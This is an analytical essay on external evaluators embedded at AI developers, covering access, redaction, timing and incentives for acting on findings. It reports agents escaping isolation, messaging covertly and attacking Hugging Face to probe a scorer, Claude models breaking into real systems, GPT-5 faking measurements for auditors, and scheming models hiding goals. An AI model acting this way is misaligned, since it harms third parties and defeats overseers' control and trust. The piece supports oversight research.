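It isn't entirely clear what those categories are. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as material that Anthropic can have removed. CNA and Clubic say METR does not get to see any of the three. Both could be true, since METR might come across such information by accident, but then the list of permitted redactions may well be longer than the three items the press has reported.

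METR's six-person team has Anthropic laptops, desks and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the team like colleagues working on alignment risks. Clubic reports that the team has signed binding agreements to protect Anthropic's secrets, and that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic withholds the model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural information when there is a strong enough reason, but this requires internal approval, so Anthropic decides whether METR's reason is strong enough.

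METR is so far the only evaluator with these rights. CNA describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information. They can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- The top tier adds employee-like access, with much the same publication rights as the middle one.

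SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. Faculty, the Accenture business that will work with Anthropic, has a wide brief that includes adversarial testing and checks on safeguards. In October, Anthropic was still working out Faculty's access and reporting terms.

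An evaluator gains most of its authority when it moves from the lowest tier to the middle one, because it can then publish an unwelcome finding over Anthropic's objection. Anthropic decides when an evaluator moves up. It keeps new reviewers on probation to give them time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship. That is a good reason to let Anthropic comment on drafts, since a newcomer may misread a result, but a weaker reason to require its approval, which would also let it block an accurate report.

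METR's November study of the speed of Anthropic's research gives some idea of what an evaluator can do with a right to publish when the developer redacts heavily. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, although it also thought the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

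A factor of two matters because a rough doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger Anthropic's compulsory outside review. Research speed and AI progress are different measures, so the 1.97 figure does not show whether Anthropic was near that threshold. But Anthropic could not stop METR from telling the public that the company's wording had made the matter look more certain than it was.

### OpenAI's four assessments

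OpenAI organised its agreements around questions. Apollo will assess four claims in two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke such behaviour, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

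Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and examine code, datasets, training results and the rewards models received. According to UA.News, this access is limited to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible or would put security or its intellectual property at risk, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining questions, and will list in each anything it could not assess.

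Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi, describes a separate rule for conversations with employees. Apollo cannot publish information that depends on what an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

If an engineer tells Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can look for proof in the training records and, if it finds any, publish the finding, subject to redaction. But if the run falls outside the agreed scope, Apollo may have no records to search. It could then tell the public that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and describe the resulting gap, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

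Such a rule has a sensible purpose, because one employee's recollection may be mistaken and a published report would give it more weight than it deserves. But the rule could also discourage employees from speaking candidly. To get an attestation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it has heard. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, so managers might be able to guess the source.

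METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, using a sample of checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and testing, and logs from the monitoring systems. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. thezvi reports that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, to follow an exercise earlier in 2026, but have not yet settled its scope.

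Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment in the later stages of training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable ones. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would also learn how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions. None of the other published terms mentions release decisions.

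Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy. Its researchers will analyse models' internal workings to help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This arrangement may lead to more safety improvements than a critical public report would, because the people who can make changes will read the results, but it gives the public less of a check on OpenAI.

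### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise of access comparable to an employee's. In its November announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI promised evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that this falls well short of the pledge. He points out that the engagements are short pilots, that the evaluators have no access to Slack (the staff messaging service), and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He regards testing whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments as the main purpose of an embedded evaluator, and none of the four assessments does this. He still welcomed the agreements because he considers the partners credible and their investigations worthwhile.

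The policy advocate Nathan Calvin similarly called METR's scope "extremely narrow" but thought the collaborations were reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a first step.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were harsher. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to thezvi, they think the structure of the new agreements makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and that the announcement is a retreat from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope during Balesni's last week at the company. Balesni asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all, given what Altman had already promised, and says nobody had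 a good answer. The three may well be unsympathetic to OpenAI after being dismissed, but they also know how much its employees can normally see.

OpenAI answered some of these points in the announcement. It said it had developed its procedures with input from the evaluators, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It also said that norms for embedded work were not yet standardised and that this was a first phase, with further engagements to come. It linked the agreements to the White House Accord, which is much vaguer than Altman's pledge. This response amounts to a case for starting with less than employee-like access, and does not show that the evaluators have such access.

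A fixed scope can make an evaluation's result clearer. "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is a definite claim, and a reader of Apollo's report will be able to see whether Apollo confirmed it, refuted it or lacked the evidence to decide. A team with broad access and no specific question might report only impressions. But a fixed scope works badly when important evidence turns up somewhere unexpected, as in the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI, The Indian Express reports. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI did extend their access, and the evaluators praised what it eventually provided, but they depended on its willingness to do so. An employee with standing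 access could have investigated the gaps without negotiating for more access.

"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, since employees differ in what they can see. Anthropic's comparison with its risk assessment teams is more useful than a general promise, because those teams do roughly the job that METR has come to do. Anthropic's terms exclude model architecture, so they don't quite match an employee's, but they are clearly closer than OpenAI's.

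### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

Evaluators had set out what they wanted before either company announced its terms. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes standards for outside evaluation, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By mid-October more than 200 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. The letter's five conditions concern independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

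Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the access that the letter's signatories want. They want evaluators to see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. By that standard, METR should be able to see the model architecture, because it belongs to Anthropic and not to a third party. The signatories also want evaluators to have candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI choosing Apollo's contacts.

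OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the number of evaluators. It has four organisations working on different questions, whereas Anthropic has one with full rights. But all four are looking at alignment and safeguards, and the Forum wanted evaluators across a range of priority risk areas.

The signatories would let a developer redact information from published reports to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but would put a time limit on the process. Allowing these redactions is a substantial concession to the companies' concern for trade secrets, and Anthropic's narrow categories are similar. However, none of the published terms includes a deadline for redactions, so a developer might delay an awkward report by reviewing it slowly. The published terms also don't address protection from retaliatory lawsuits or funding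 that would continue after an unflattering report, both of which the Forum considers part of the minimum.

The Forum cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt more widely, and lists METR's pilot among the standard's early uses. The pilot allowed silent exits and some unmarked redactions. So an arrangement can apparently count as an early use of AEF-1 without meeting all of the letter's conditions for embedded work.

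Evaluators have accepted less than the letter's signatories demanded. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed it in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce agreed to a six-week engagement without the right to publish its results on internal-only models. According to UA.News, Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure, a description that suggests it too had wanted more. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has since said only that its report will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

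The Forum's signatories asked in their letter for prompt and unfiltered communication with a company's board. Of their requests, this would give evaluators the most influence over a decision. They did not ask for a temporary hold, a veto, or even a duty to respond to recommendations. Access to the board could matter a great deal at OpenAI, where directors have power over releases. None of the three arrangements' published terms include a right to such access.

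## Do findings arrive early enough to change anything?

An evaluator with good access can still report too late for the developer to do much about the problem. Suppose the filter that lets through 15% of harmful requests takes three weeks to rebuild and one week to retest. If the evaluator reports the problem two months before release, the developer can finish this work without delaying the release. If the report comes five days before release, the developer must either release the model with the faulty filter or delay by 23 days. Even if the evaluator had the right to hold the release for 14 days, the hold would expire nine days before the retest was complete.

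The options narrow, and their cost changes, as the model moves towards the public.

| When the finding arrives | What the developer can still do | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Pause the run, correct the data or rewards, return to an earlier checkpoint, tighten the controls around the model | Computing time and some lost progress |
| Before internal deployment | Retrain, limit which staff and tools the model can reach, add monitoring, protect the model from theft | Slower research, because staff wait for the model or use a restricted one |
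| Days before release | Adjust filters, switch off abilities, restrict access; retrain only if the date moves | A late launch, lost sales, ground lost to rivals |
| After release | Change filters, close accounts, withdraw the model from its own service | Disrupted customers and harm already done; no recall of a model that people have downloaded |

Early in training, the developer can change what the model learns. In the last few days before release, the developer can mostly change only the systems around the model, so an evaluator who reports a problem in what the model has learned is in effect asking for a delay.

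### How long testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation saves time on existing tests, but it helps less when a model does something unexpected and the evaluator has to design a new test, debug it and run it again. Across the industry, outside reviewers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

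Evaluators reported some longer reviews in 2026, but no release had to wait for them. METR describes two exercises, published in March and October, in which its staff spent three weeks stress-testing internal monitoring at Anthropic and then at OpenAI, where a Redwood Research employee joined them. Both found weaknesses. METR's study of the speed of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and covered several unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and its staff were already using unreleased models in their research when the study came out on 5 November.

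### The case against waiting for the finished model

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) sets out the basic objection, that a test just before release comes too late for dangers that arise while the model is still inside the company. Testing before sale makes sense for products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public before it is released: thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model itself could pursue goals that nobody gave it.

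METR also points out that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can take a model off the market or stop its staff using it, but once the model exists, somebody can steal it. METR therefore wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still considers tests before release necessary because they can catch dangers that come from customers.

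Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) gives another reason why the finished model may be the wrong thing to examine. Apollo is concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model would escape detection only if it chose carefully when to misbehave and its reasoning were too obscure for people to follow. A checkpoint from halfway through training might fail to meet one of these conditions. For instance, it might reason openly about pleasing its graders in order to protect a hidden goal. Later training could then remove the visible reasoning but leave the goal.

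Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment to catch this:

- *Checkpoint tests* look for such behaviour at several points in training.
- *Data inspections* examine what the model learned from, including the tasks and the rewards.
- *Process reviews* examine how the developer reacted to warning signs.

The process reviews address the risk that a developer that sees alarming reasoning may train the model on nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once is understandable, but a developer that does it many times may end up with a model that looks better without being better.

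Tests of a finished model can also mislead because the model may realise it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator with only a customer's access could not have run this experiment. Earlier checkpoints can recognise tests too, so testing earlier does not solve this problem unless the evaluator also gets deeper access.

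Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also hopes to carry out these assessments itself, and has since agreed to do some of this work at OpenAI. Its argument for them relies more on how little effort they take than on evidence that anyone has caught a scheming model this way.

### What early access costs

A model keeps changing after an early checkpoint and may become more capable before release, as GPT-4 did after ARC's tests. Evaluators who test early can therefore miss a problem in the released model or report one that later training fixes. Apollo accepts part of this. It thinks a rise and later fall in ordinary misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions, is weaker evidence about scheming than a similar pattern in power-seeking would be.

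This objection is strong for decisions about releasing the final model but much weaker for decisions about whether the checkpoint itself is safe to run, because a checkpoint with the wrong tools can do damage during testing.

Security is the other main worry. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as an algorithm. The developer can protect bulk data by keeping the work on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. For an algorithm, which an evaluator can remember, it has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Attackers may also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a nonprofit with standing access to several companies'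 unreleased models would be a more tempting target.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also have information to protect. A developer that sees the questions in a private test could train on them, which would make the test worthless. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards for remote testing that would protect both sides. Apollo thinks deeper access and security are compatible but acknowledges that the infrastructure still has to be built.

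Outside evaluation may cause less delay than developers fear. Testing a finished model holds up its release, but evaluators can study a model while training continues. They also don't need continuous access. UK AISI suggests testing when the risk is likely to have risen: when a model in training overtakes the previous best, when the developer makes a significant change after release, or when outside developments let users get more out of the model.

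### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test bypassed the controls that were meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

A right to veto releases would not have prevented this. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of that model on 26 June. But the version of Sol involved had weaker safeguards than the one customers were using, because OpenAI was measuring the most it could do.

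Warning signs appeared during training, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Staff made repairs and the cybersecurity tests resumed. The attack began within days.

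The relevant behaviour was visible about six weeks before the attack, which is the best available support for examining training runs. It doesn't prove that outsiders would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's staff had the evidence and did not make the connection, and an outside team might have missed it too.

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI (2026) says it worked with outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, from the early days of its response. It reached an agreement with METR and Redwood on 29 July, 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face and about two months after its own team had noticed the messages.

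*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the evaluators received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. Until their last visit, they had only about 285 of those records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They also spoke in some depth to nine researchers. The three evaluators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they considered unreliable, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits.

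The evaluators could not run the prototype themselves because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. The precaution was sensible, but it prevented the evaluators from checking how the model would behave in a slightly different situation.

The agreement covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added one about whether the test's design had contributed. The evaluators could ask what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had hidden anything. The agreement excluded the May training events, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. So the evaluators could explain the attack in detail without finding out how training had produced the behaviour or whether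 the repairs would work.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the law to compel access after serious incidents if companies would not grant it.

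### What OpenAI decided afterwards

OpenAI took several of its main decisions before the evaluators published on 26 August:

- By 21 July, it was tightening controls on its research systems, at some cost to the speed of research.
- By 28 July, it had withdrawn the prototype. It also restricted tests of advanced models that could run code or reach outside tools, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.
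- On 18 August, it said that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports.

On 26 August, OpenAI also promised stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life, better isolation of its tests and much more computing power for monitoring.

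It is hard to tell how much the outside evaluators influenced any of this. OpenAI had two private drafts from them by mid-August and says their assessment informed its own analysis. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the incident itself and early evidence of what Astra could do. The agreement did not cover assessing the remedies, so the evaluators had no formal opportunity to recommend different ones.

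### METR's proposal and the inquiry at Anthropic

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed a standard process for investigating such incidents. Companies would log them and look closely at the worst, and independent researchers would lead or thoroughly review those investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, read complete records and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause.

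METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Its work at OpenAI was much closer to the narrower kind.

METR's inquiry at Anthropic has more opportunity to change something. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed the incidents with its testing partner, Irregular, which Anthropic says was also running its own investigation. In August, before METR's inquiry began, Anthropic was collecting records for it and came across a set that its first search had missed. The records led Anthropic to a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

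Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks, compared with the two days OpenAI originally planned. Anthropic says that METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with it. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

Anthropic's change of mind shows why the extra time matters. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way, and said it had relied too much on the models' account. An outside team with only a few days might have made the same mistake.

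Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes changes the company made the previous month, while METR's review was still being planned. Its pre-release audits had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviours involved, so a finding that came seven months after the first incident could still affect whether a later model is judged ready for release.

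## How can an evaluator with no veto change what a developer does?

In July and August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators had not verified the fixes, but if OpenAI's account is right, their findings led it to make changes that they had no announced power to order.

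### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) introduced the distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, actual influence over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she has little reason to if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

In their basic model, a boss and a subordinate investigate several possible projects. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. Each learns either everything or nothing. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite project, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because his favourite is worth something to her on average and a random choice could be disastrous. If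 neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore effectively chooses the project with probability (1 − E)e, even though the boss has the formal right to decide.

The same reasoning applies with a developer as the boss and an evaluator as the subordinate. If the developer has a 60% chance of understanding some risk by its own efforts (E = 0.6) and the evaluator has a 50% chance (e = 0.5), the evaluator's view prevails with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, the chance that only the evaluator understands the risk. If the developer's chance is only 30%, that probability rises to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the evaluator has more influence even though its rights and skill are the same.

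An evaluator can be very influential simply because the developer's own safety work is poor, which is not good for safety. The chance that either the evaluator or the developer understands the risk is 80% in the first case and 65% in the second.

Aghion and Tirole also let both sides choose how hard to investigate. The subordinate makes less effort when the boss is likely to be informed, because an informed boss will ignore his advice. Giving him the formal right to decide makes him work harder, but the boss loses control. This is an argument for giving evaluators some decision rights. It is probably weaker for researchers who would investigate dangerous models anyway, though even they have limited time and must choose which company's models to examine.

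### Where the theory fits evaluators badly

Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, good for the boss. But an evaluator may recommend a delay that costs the developer money and mainly benefits people outside the company, so a developer who knows nothing about the risk except what the evaluator says could believe all of it and still refuse to delay.

The theory also assumes that nothing happens until somebody informed proposes it, whereas a planned release usually goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Aghion and Tirole find that urgency gives a subordinate more influence, because a boss in a hurry investigates less and is more likely to accept the subordinate's proposal. A few days before a launch, the proposal is the product team's plan to release, so urgency reduces the evaluator's influence.

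Multiplying (1 − E) by e is correct only if the evaluator and the developer learn independently, but the evaluator depends on the developer for access. If the evaluator sees only documents that the developer's staff already understand, it will never know something they don't, and the 0.20 in the first example falls to zero.

The developer can therefore reduce e by restricting access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Someone who tests only the finished model will learn little about those risks.

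Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But if Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Employees also have to be willing to talk to evaluators. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. The three have a grievance and were no longer at OpenAI to observe the effect. But Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, so he knew how much such work depends on staff who feel free to help.

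Reporting a problem does little when the developer already knows about it. OpenAI's staff had noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator who reported the same activity would have helped only by getting someone to take it more seriously. If a developer has understood a risk and accepted it, an evaluator can change its decision only by changing what it stands to lose.

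### Publication and the price of a fix

Suppose a developer could fix a problem for $8 million. If it leaves the problem alone and the public finds out, it will lose $40 million in customers, legal costs and management time. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the fix prevents the whole loss.

Suppose a problem in a model would cost the developer $8 million to fix and $40 million if it became public. Without an evaluator, there is a 10% chance that it becomes public, so the expected loss is $4 million and a developer interested only in money will not fix it. If an evaluator finds the problem and has the right to publish, the chance rises to 80% and the expected loss to $32 million, so the fix is worth paying for. The break-even point is a 20% chance, at which the expected loss equals the $8 million cost of the fix.

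An evaluator may be able to get a developer to fix a problem without ever publishing a damaging report, as long as the developer believes early enough that the evaluator would publish it.

Redaction can undo all this, as can the power to end the relationship. The cases below add some invented costs of lost trust.

| What the developer does | Chance that the problem becomes public | Expected loss without the fix | Does the $8 million fix pay? |
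|---|---|---|---|
| Redacts the finding, and the evaluator may not mention it | 10% | $4 million | No |
| Redacts the finding, and the evaluator announces the gap | 15%, plus $3 million in lost trust | $9 million | Yes, just |
| Ends the relationship, and the evaluator must stay silent | 10%, plus $2 million in lost trust | $6 million | No |
| Ends the relationship, and the evaluator may still publish | 80%, plus $2 million in lost trust | $34 million | Yes |

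An evaluator's right to say that something is missing can thus be worth having even if the evaluator cannot say what it is. The example also suggests that the right to publish should outlast the contract. Otherwise, the developer will save money by ending the contract whenever the resulting loss of trust costs it less than $4 million.

An evaluator that fears losing its access may publish less, even if the developer never ends that access. If it would publish only a quarter of the awkward findings it could, the 80% falls to 20% and the developer no longer gains by making the repair.

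METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and it says this had some effect on its 2026 pilot. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out claims it couldn't defend is good practice, but discouraging comparisons is a greater loss, because a company that looks worse than its rivals has a commercial reason to improve.

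In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. These are allegations, but the suit is evidence that exposure can harm a developer. We can learn little from it about the effect of evaluators' reports, because OpenAI itself had announced its agents' part in the attack. METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research raised concern in the field about AI systems building more powerful ones, Boise State Public Radio reports, but that concern isn't evidence that Anthropic changed what it does.

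Sometimes fixing a problem would cost a developer more than bad publicity would. Suppose the same fix would also delay a release by 23 days, at $2 million a day. The delay adds $46 million, bringing the total cost to $54 million, which is more than the $40 million the developer would lose if publication were certain.

Publishing a weakness before the developer fixes it can also help attackers. Software security researchers handle this problem with disclosure deadlines. The developer's $40 million also leaves out harm to anyone else. If the problem could do $500 million of damage to people who have no claim on the company, fixing it may be well worthwhile even when the fix costs the developer more than it saves.

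### A passage in the system card

An evaluator can also reach the public through the developer's own system card. Because customers and journalists will read the evaluator's findings there, the staff who build the safeguards have a reason to fix an embarrassing problem before the card is published. However, readers usually see the card when the model comes out, too late to influence that release.

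The developer controls the system card, so a short summary there may leave out findings the evaluator considers important. An evaluator with the right to publish separately can report them itself. Apollo did this for GPT-5 in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, which contains a deeper analysis of the model's deceptive behaviour. GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but it would still submit false measurements to auditors and break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. A reader who saw only the comparison with o3 could be too reassured.

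The same caution applies to Apollo's later work on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the summary on its *Scheming research* page, Apollo says it found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This finding is useful to someone deciding whether to replace one of those models with Sol, but it does not establish whether the risk from the older models was acceptable.

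### Directors and regulators

Press accounts of OpenAI's November agreements left out a term that could give Transluce, one of the evaluators, considerable influence. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its complete, unredacted findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee if other routes fail. The committee will therefore learn what Transluce finds about internal-only models, even though Transluce may not share those findings with the public.

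Aghion and Tirole's theory fits this channel better than it fits the relationship between evaluator and developer. The board is the boss, with formal authority over managers who know much more about the company. Suppose the directors have a 20% chance of understanding a risk and the managers have a 90% chance. The managers get their way when they understand the risk and the directors don't, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If an evaluator's report raises the directors' chance to 60%, that probability falls to 0.36. The report helps the directors use the authority they already have, without giving the evaluator any new rights.

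Directors who understand the risk may still agree with management and let the release go ahead. They may also act too late. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so its final report can hardly affect a model that OpenAI releases before January. Its right to raise disputes directly could be more useful, because Transluce can use it before the final report.

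An evaluator can report the finding to a regulator, which may be able to demand records, warn the public or go to court. The developer cannot end its relationship with the state as it could with a nonprofit. Reporting puts little pressure on the developer if the regulator lacks the relevant powers or the expertise to judge the evidence. A confidentiality agreement may also stop the evaluator from reporting, unless the agreement or the law provides an exception.

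### Refusing to take part

An evaluator can decline the work, or do it and refuse to let the developer use its name. This works if the developer wants the credibility the name brings. OpenAI and Anthropic have both advertised their connection with METR, so they would lose some of that credibility if METR refused, especially if it explained why.

The threat of refusal has two weaknesses. The developer may find a less demanding evaluator, and the public can learn very little from an unexplained absence, because an evaluator may be missing for lack of staff or time. Refusal also harms safety, since the evaluator gives up whatever it could have discovered from the inside.

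Evaluators have mostly accepted limited terms and described the limits publicly. Transluce will report what extra access it asked for, whether OpenAI agreed, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls similar reporting rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. These rights let an evaluator take part without seeming to approve of the conditions. They also give the developer a small incentive not to refuse requests, though probably a very weak one if few people read the section on limitations.

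### Why a developer may discount a warning

All these channels depend on somebody believing the evaluator. Many evaluators went into this work because they worry about AI, and a developer may suspect that they would recommend caution whatever they found.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the general problem, in which a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the messages convey more information when the two sides' preferences are closer.

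Suppose a risk is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. The developer wants its precautions to match the risk, while the evaluator always wants them 10 points higher. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the precautions and what it wants. If the developer took the evaluator's risk scores literally, the evaluator would add 10 to each. The developer would expect this and subtract 10, the evaluator would add more, and soon the developer could no longer learn the risk from the scores.

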